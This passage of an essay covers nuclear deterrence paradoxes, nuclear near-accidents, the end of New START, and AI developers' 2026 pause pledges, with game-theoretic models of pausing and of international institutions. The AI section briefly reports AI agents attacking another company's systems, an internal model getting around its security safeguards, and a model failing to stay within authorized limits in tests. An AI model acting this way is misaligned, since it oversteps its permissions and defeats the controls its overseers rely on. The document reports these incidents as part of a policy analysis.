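- The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 100 million. If the defender sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 1 percent. If the defender is bluffing, it is 10 percent, because spies may find out. The sincere intention leads to 2 million deaths on average and the bluff to 10 million. Kavka assumes that when so many lives are at stake, and the risk of doing something inherently evil is small, people should do whatever has the best expected results. The defender should therefore form the intention. But once the attack has happened, retaliation would do nothing except kill another 100 million people, so it would be wrong.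 Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do.

This conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend to do wrong. Kavka thinks that belief is reasonable in ordinary cases, where an intention matters mainly because it leads to the act. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the situation that would call for the act never arises.

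The second paradox is that a rational and morally good person could not form this intention. Saying "I will retaliate", however resolutely, isn't the same as intending it. Someone who knows they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and who acts on such reasons, can't also plan to retaliate. A vengeful person could, so virtue can prevent someone from doing the right thing, which in this case is forming the intention.

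It seems to follow that a good person should try to become a worse one, which is the third paradox. The defender might go through a kind of reeducation, hoping to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this with handing control of the weapons to someone vengeful or to a machine that retaliates automatically, two methods strategists had already discussed. In his version, the vengeful agent is the defender's own future self. He adds that a government already corrupt enough to intend retaliation might be wrong to reform.

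If Kavka is right, benevolence can leave a country less safe than vengefulness would. But his argument weakens as the threatened retaliation becomes more destructive, so an intention to carry out a threat of omnicide is the hardest to justify. If retaliation killed 2 billion people through famine, the sincere intention in the example would cause 21 million deaths on average, while the bluff would still cause 10 million. The superpower Kavka describes fears that its retaliation might add enough fallout to destroy the human race, which fits poorly with his third condition.

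### Bluffing, and two philosophers' replies

Kavka concedes that bluffing would usually be promising, so special deterrent situations may be rare. But a large government might fail to keep the bluff secret, and many strategists believed that deterrence required a real intention. A defender could also try to form the intention and fall back on bluffing if that failed. Britain's system makes a bluff easier to conceal. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters may forbid retaliation, but an enemy can't read them.

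David Gauthier at first argued that retaliation could be rational. According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), he reasoned that it is rational to adopt an intention if one gains by adopting it, and that acting on a rational intention is also rational, even when the act itself does only harm. The philosopher Mark Vorobej used Gauthier's standard to argue the opposite. He reasoned that after an attack, the most useful disposition is *not* to retaliate, so retaliation is then irrational, and so is intending it beforehand.

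Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew his defense of deterrence. He now held that a rational person would carry out a threat that had failed to deter only if they would still be better off than if they had never adopted a policy of making threats. For example, a company that has earned $10 million from its policy of punishing rivals' price cuts can spend $1 million on punishing one and still come out ahead. But no past benefit could make up for carrying out what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat", which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. Since a rational person would not carry out such a threat, they could not sincerely make one. Gauthier admits that this may leave them unable to protect themselves when only such a threat would work.

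MacIntosh proposes instead that people in this position change what they want, so that they prefer to retaliate. This resembles the self-corruption that troubled Kavka, but MacIntosh considers it rationally required.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) accepts Kavka's first paradox but finds nothing inconsistent in it, because forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, and one can be right while the other is wrong. A missile officer who really intended useless revenge would be both a protector of his country and a man prepared to commit a massacre, and Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on him.

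However, Lewis calls the application to real nuclear deterrence "completely bogus". A president whose country had suffered a nuclear attack would not know how much was left, what the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. A counterattack might be pointless, but nobody could know that. Officers can therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right, and Lewis thinks this intention is frightening enough to deter anyone. Even a strike aimed only at the enemy's unfired missiles would cause destruction far beyond them.

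Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny replied that a threat of total retaliation must remain in the background to keep a limited war from escalating. The United States did have plans for "massive attack options". Lewis answered that a government can make plans it never intends to follow, and that officers who did intend useless slaughter should lose their posts.

Lewis's answer is convincing for a president who is unsure what has survived a real attack. But a president who can't tell how bad an attack has been may also be unable to tell whether there has been one, and might then retaliate when no attack has happened.

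### The Cuban missile crisis

Schelling (1960) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. Analysts had a real case to study two years later, in October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sent the missiles partly to protect Cuba from invasion and partly to offset the American lead in long-range weapons. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites, but he ordered a naval blockade instead.

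Neither Khrushchev nor Kennedy wanted a war. On October 26, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they should not pull on the ends of a rope in which they had tied "the knot of war". Two days later he agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

On October 27, between the letter and the agreement, several things happened that neither leader had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy's decision not to strike back at once kept the incident from escalating. The same day, another U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. The pilot got out before the two sides met, largely by luck.

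Meanwhile, American destroyers had found the Soviet submarine B-59 and were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew apparently never learned of it. They had lost contact with Moscow, their batteries were low and the heat was making men faint. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

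Other Soviet veterans have disputed Orlov's story. In Arkhipov's own account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing, and the captain might have mistaken this for an attack. It isn't clear how close the captain came to using the torpedo. In both versions, communications had failed and one person's judgment kept the torpedo from being used. Luck also played a part, since Arkhipov could have been aboard any of the four submarines on the mission.

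Kennedy's restraint mattered more than he knew. Soviet forces in Cuba had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence had not found, so the invasion his military chiefs favored might have met a nuclear response. But Kennedy and Khrushchev, though cautious and well-intentioned, did not control what a submarine captain or a lost pilot did, and they had created the situation in which those men could start a war.

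### Petrov and other false alarms

Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, since Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rockets.

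The satellite warning system failed, and Petrov's judgment stopped the error from going further, but he could not have launched anything himself. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet commanders would not have retaliated on a satellite warning alone, so the procedures might have prevented a launch even if Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine. The danger was in how frightened leaders would have responded to such a report in the few minutes available, which nobody can know.

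Other incidents had a variety of causes:

- In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a missile attack, which officers doubted partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.
- In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming sequence before a single switch prevented an explosion.
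- In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack, until officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing.
- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced reports of incoming missiles whose numbers kept changing, and officers again found no sign of them on other sensors.
- In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile because Norway's advance notice had not reached them, and the alarm went as far as President Boris Yeltsin before the rocket's path showed that it was harmless.

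Procedures worked in 1979 and 1980, when operators compared sources and found that they disagreed. The bomb in North Carolina had several safeguards, but all except one had failed. In 1960, Khrushchev's travel plans served as a safeguard only by chance, since they were not part of the warning system.

### How organizations cause accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear operations, the political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that good people and careful procedures can prevent such incidents, even with enough practice. He compares two schools of thought. One holds that organizations can make dangerous work extremely safe if their leaders put safety first, train people well and add backups. The other, which began with the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where the parts affect each other in ways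 nobody foresees and events move too fast for anyone to intervene.

Sagan found that the nuclear record fit Perrow's view better. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that sent pilots up in nuclear-armed fighters. They were starting to take off when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights to stop them.

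The guard, the pilots and the officer all did their jobs conscientiously. The danger came from the alarm system, which was meant to make the bases safer. Sagan argues that backups can cause accidents in this way. In January 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber in the area so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. A nuclear explosion from one of the bombs could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders would have seen what they expected from a Soviet attack. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but their design prevented a nuclear explosion.

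Backups can also fail together if they share a weakness. Three independent checks that each miss an error one time in a hundred will all miss it one time in a million. But if a bad power supply disables all three once in every thousand cases, they will all fail about one time in a thousand.

Sagan found that organizations often had reasons not to learn from their mistakes. Officers who reported a near accident risked blame, and secrecy kept the lessons from others. Commanders also had goals besides safety, such as keeping their forces ready to fight.

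### How strong the case for safety is

All these incidents ended without a nuclear war, and there are at least two hopeful explanations. One is a moral taboo. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that people came to regard nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable, and that this restrained leaders when deterrence would not have. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, though neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons of its own. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo in 1953 and wanted to get rid of it, which suggests that he already felt constrained by it.

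Tannenwald's account gives good intentions more credit than deterrence theory does, because it includes concern for the people on the other side. Critics think leaders mostly had practical reasons for not using the bomb, such as a lack of suitable targets and the fear of encouraging others to use it. The public's aversion is also weaker than the word "taboo" implies. In a survey experiment that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that killed 100,000 civilians if it saved about 20,000 American soldiers. A taboo can also only influence people who know what they are deciding, and an officer who wrongly thinks his country is under nuclear attack may believe the other side has already broken it.

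The other hopeful explanation is that the near accidents did not come very close to causing a nuclear war. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist who reviewed the known cases in 2017, credits human prudence and effective safeguards more than luck. A false alarm that officers identify within minutes is arguably a success for the warning system. Some historians also doubt that the Soviet leadership came anywhere near attacking during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, which people often count as a close call.

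The skeptics are probably right about many individual cases, since several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone launched a missile. But if 20 incidents each had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was 18 percent. Their objection is also stronger for false alarms in quiet times than for the Cuban crisis, when officers had much more reason to believe the worst.

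The record of non-use is also evidence, but it is consistent with a wide range of risks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so two or more rivals have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 4 percent every year, the chance of getting through that period without one would have been only about 4 percent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance would have been 46 percent, and with 0.1 percent, it would have been 93 percent. The record fits both of these lower risks reasonably well, but only the 1 percent risk would make a nuclear war likely within a century. The earlier estimates of famine suggest that even such a war would probably not kill almost everyone, so the risk of omnicide from nuclear war is lower than these yearly figures.

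### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on February 5, 2026. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its expiry ended more than half a century of limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, although both countries said they were still observing the limits.

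Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Washington considered a treaty with Russia alone outdated, while Russia wanted any broader one to cover Britain and France. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, with some 1,700 deployed. Those deployed exceed the old limit partly because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead. China has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030. It has refused to join the talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals.

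In February, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021, and told each other that arms talks should start quickly. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was still waiting for the talks to begin, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). On October 20, he called the absence of any treaty "extremely dangerous", the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

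On November 19, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no timetable or arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

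The sentence about nuclear war comes from a joint statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in Geneva in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping prepare the way for the 1987 treaty that eliminated a category of missiles and the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. The new declaration might do the same, particularly since China has joined it. But Reagan and Gorbachev followed their statement with years of detailed negotiation. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in January 2022. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats to discourage other countries from intervening.

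## AI developers' promises of restraint

Since 2023, the leaders of the main AI companies have warned that their technology could cause human extinction, and they have competed to build it. In 2026, some of them paused parts of their work, though no law required it. Their conduct is a current test of whether people who fear a catastrophe will hold back when their rivals may not.

### From a warning to a conditional promise

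In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. So did hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. The signatories expressed aversion to omnicide but did not promise to give anything up to prevent it.

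Two months earlier, Elon Musk had signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. No major developer did so, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. It compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But developers could have prepared in other ways, and they seem to have done little. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which was not a neutral judge because it had organized the pause letter, graded seven developers on their readiness for extreme risks from future AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the highest grade was Anthropic's D.

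In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made one of the firmest promises, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

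In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that help to develop their successors. The company's pledge that month to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, which calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

The next month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank IFP, they wanted the US government to gain the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from July 28, has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Some employees evidently thought that signing under their own names could harm them.

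### Pauses and appeals

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents attacked another company's systems. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected customers in early September.

On September 12, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that agents with the same faults but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

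1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that somebody can check what they do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on other people. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

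Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. He wrote that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

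Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But after a summit in late September, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, though it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

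OpenAI paused again that month, stopping the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around its security safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

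On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

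Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out.

### Whether good intentions gave way

One reading of these events is that good intentions give way under competition. Anthropic promised to pause, then made that promise depend on its lead over rivals, and later on what those rivals did. Amodei now thinks only a law can make every company comply. Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's version of pacing allows such releases, but they show that a developer that waits risks falling behind its competitors.

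However, a developer that makes a conditional promise may still take the danger seriously, because benevolent parties in an assurance game would make the same promise. Anthropic's reason for changing its policy is an example of Tan's "saviour premium", which can motivate a benevolent developer but is also a convenient excuse for one that only wants to win.

The opposite reading is that developers did pause, without a treaty and to their own disadvantage. OpenAI has said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), it also put off selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *OpenAI and Anthropic Call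 for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that during the latest delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. On this reading, the companies showed more than aversion because they accepted losses, though nobody outside them can say exactly how large those losses were.

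The pauses were short and partial. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and released two updated models on November 9. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so it had business reasons to stop as well as moral ones. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

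The record suggests that developers will give up some of their lead for safety, but none of these pauses shows that a developer would keep waiting after a rival had overtaken it.

Whether that much restraint is enough depends on how long safety research takes. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland wants developers to pause as soon as possible and governments to negotiate during the pause. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A leader in AI could do much of the safety work alone if Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly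 reduce the risk, but would run out of time if Lifland is right.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this choice for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets through this period in 18 months. These are the chances of catastrophe if the leader begins any pause at the start of the period:

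| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A pause helps because safety research continues while AI systems stop improving. In Gan's model, danger comes both from using powerful systems and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later stage. A racing developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety and 50 percent on capabilities, but during a pause it spends both shares on safety. By Gan's formulas, a year-long pause cuts the danger at each later stage by about 89 percent. A six-week pause would cut it by about 23 percent if a developer stopped all its capability research, which Anthropic has not done.

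The follower's cooperation makes little difference in the first year because the leader creates most of the danger. In an all-out race, the leader's program accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk and the follower's for 13. When only the leader pauses, those figures fall to 19 and 10.

This apparently strong support for unilateral restraint depends on an assumption that Gan calls "first-arrival closure", which is that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both programs, for example by using its AI to stop the other side's from doing harm. If the follower's program runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent when only the leader pauses and 99 percent when both race. Even a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79 percent. The leader's caution then does very little to protect humanity, because a less careful program reaches the same level later.

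The results also depend on other assumptions. Gan takes the leader's own risk at full speed, 75 percent, from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. If that figure were 25 percent, racing would carry a risk of only 28 percent. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months, a unilateral pause at the best time would leave a risk of 49 percent, compared with 87 percent for racing. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, so the model is more useful for showing what the benefit of a pause depends on than for predicting how large that benefit would be.

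### Why a pause alone runs out

In Gan's model, a leader that stops will eventually lose its lead, but more slowly than one might expect. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, it has less to learn from the leader, so its progress slows.

Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and the follower advances 10 units a month, 2 through its own research and 8 by copying. If the leader stops and copying slows in proportion to the gap, the follower is still about 19 units behind after six months and advancing by only about 4.5 units a month. It catches up after about 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up, gives the same figure. The leader can therefore pause for up to about twice its six-month lead without falling behind.

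If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same and they can wait longer. In this model, the main benefit of an agreement is that it allows a second and third year of pausing, which the leader could not take alone.

The 12-month limit is as much political as technical. If the leader waited 36 months while the follower continued, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A government willing to trail for a time could therefore pause longer. Few governments would probably take that chance, especially if a temporary lead gave the follower a military advantage.

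Competing American companies have less time to pause than the leading country in Gan's model because their resources are more alike. A follower with the leader's computing power would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, even without copying. By the same formula, it would close a three-month gap in about 2.6 months, so a complete halt of six weeks would use up more than half of that time. These estimates are rough because they apply a model of countries to companies.

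Gan's model is also a reason for caution about Amodei's waiting period. Gan tests a similar rule, under which researchers must use an older AI model to develop the next one. If only the leader follows the rule, the risk from its own program alone falls from 75 to 68 percent, but the total risk rises from 80 to 87 percent. The rule slows the leader late in the dangerous period, when its systems are most powerful, and gives the follower time to catch up. A law that bound only American companies could raise the total risk in the same way, depending on how far behind their foreign rivals are and how long the wait is.

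### How long an agreement could last

A mutual pause also depends on discovering cheating in time. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

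That chance becomes harder to maintain because both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. One that started after a year would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, so inspectors would have to work faster, which would cost more. After about 19 months, the inspections would cost more than the countries gained from cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it could not begin.

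These dates follow from payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The agreement also lasts longer, until about month 25, if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, because cooperation is then worth more to both. But a mutual pause that is stable today may not be stable in two years, even if neither country's intentions change.

### Whether the developers mean it

All of this takes the developers' stated fears at face value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Limiting everyone's progress might protect the leading company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion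 on the stock market eleven days before Amodei published the plan. Its shares rose by about 7 percent the morning the delay became news, though index fund purchases may explain some of the rise.

Calls for rules that bind everyone are weak evidence of sincerity, because a developer that feared the technology and a leading developer that wanted to keep others from catching up would both make them. Unilateral delays are better evidence because they are costly signals in Kydd's sense, though an insincere company might accept a small loss to improve its reputation. A delay is therefore stronger evidence if it is long and attracts little attention.

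Anthropic's latest delay partly passes this test. Its October investor filing had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they were free to publish their findings without the company's permission.

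Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees know the systems well, and those who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. Their concern is some independent evidence that the fear inside these companies is real, but it does not show that the people in charge would act on it if doing so meant losing.

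Better evidence would come from what executives do when safety and competitive advantage clearly conflict. They might keep a pause in place after a rival moves ahead, support a rule that hurts their own company more than its competitors, or lobby in private for the limits they request in public. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders could test that promise only if the company said in advance what evidence would lead it to stop and let someone else judge whether that evidence had appeared.

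## What institutions add to good intentions

An outside judge with the power to tell Anthropic when to stop would be a small institution. An institution here means a lasting set of rules with people to apply them, such as a laboratory's safety committee or the United Nations. It can work without improving anyone's motives, by changing what the parties know about each other or what each gains by defecting.

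The kind of institution that would help depends on why a party would otherwise do harm:

| Why a party might act | Remedy | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that others won't hold back | Assurance | Inspectors show each side what the other is doing |
| Temptation to gain at others' expense | Sanctions, or a share of the gains | Defecting no longer pays |
| Misjudgment of the danger | Joint decision | One optimist can't act for everybody |
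| Malice | Interception | Police stop the attacker before the attack |

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. Inspectors can reassure two frightened governments, but a government that wants to get ahead will exploit whatever the inspectors miss. A vote can correct the errors of well-meaning scientists, which is the purpose of the principle of conformity, but a terrorist will ignore the result.

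Sanctions can also replace one problem with a smaller one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 3 if both hold back and 4 if it alone defects. Suppose any country that joins a treaty must hold back and impose a penalty of 2 on a country that stays out and defects. If one country joins, the other gets 3 by joining too and only 2 by defecting. But if neither joins, nobody imposes the penalty, and each gets 2 by defecting, while a country that joined alone would get 1. This is now an assurance game, in which a country should join if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to join.

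Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) reach a similar result in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* for agreements that tie trade to a shared goal such as limiting climate change. At best, tying the two together creates a coordination game. That may be enough, since Barrett (2016) considers the international system very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination.

### Protection that depends on the least careful

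A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up, so that one country's extra effort makes up for another's neglect. Hirshleifer (1983) described two other possibilities in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

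Suppose three countries put 10, 8 and 1 units of effort into preventing a disaster:

| Rule | Protection now | If the most careful country adds 5 | If the least careful country adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Best shot | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The economist Scott Barrett applies the same distinction globally. According to Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, one capable country could build a system to divert an asteroid, while slowing climate change takes most large countries but not small ones like Monaco. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any place where it survives.

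When any one party could use a weapon to kill everyone, restraint is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends mostly on the least careful party. For example, if nine laboratories each have a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking a lethal virus each year and a tenth has a one-in-100 chance, the total annual risk is about 1.1 percent. Halving the risk at each of the nine careful laboratories would lower the total only to 1.0 percent, while making the tenth as careful as the others would lower it to 0.1 percent.

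Hirshleifer found that people tend to come closer to providing enough of the good under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, even though the rule seems like it should make cooperation harder. A country that cuts its effort below everyone else's lowers its own protection too, and nobody can make up the difference. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the survival of a community may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that confirmed people free ride least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule.

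Large groups do worse than small ones. In experiments that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990, pairs of players usually settled on the highest effort, while groups of about 15 soon fell to the lowest. Players in the large groups had no reason to shirk, but each expected that someone else would.

In the campaign against smallpox, the problem was instead that some countries couldn't do their part. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that eradication brought the world benefits worth more than 400 times its cost, yet governments were slow to pay for it and it very nearly failed. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that Brazil and many African countries at first declined to start vaccination programs, although infections kept crossing borders. From 1967, dedicated money allowed the World Health Organization to bring in reluctant countries,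 and in 1980 it declared the disease eradicated.

An institution that pools contributions can concentrate on the largest contributors, punish those who shirk and ignore a few small holdouts. When safety depends on the least careful party, an institution has to include everybody, find out who that party is, and then help or compel it. If a government lacks trained staff, money and training would make its laboratories safer, but punishment would not. Money and training would not change the mind of a government that wanted a weapon.

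### Bostrom's two governance gaps

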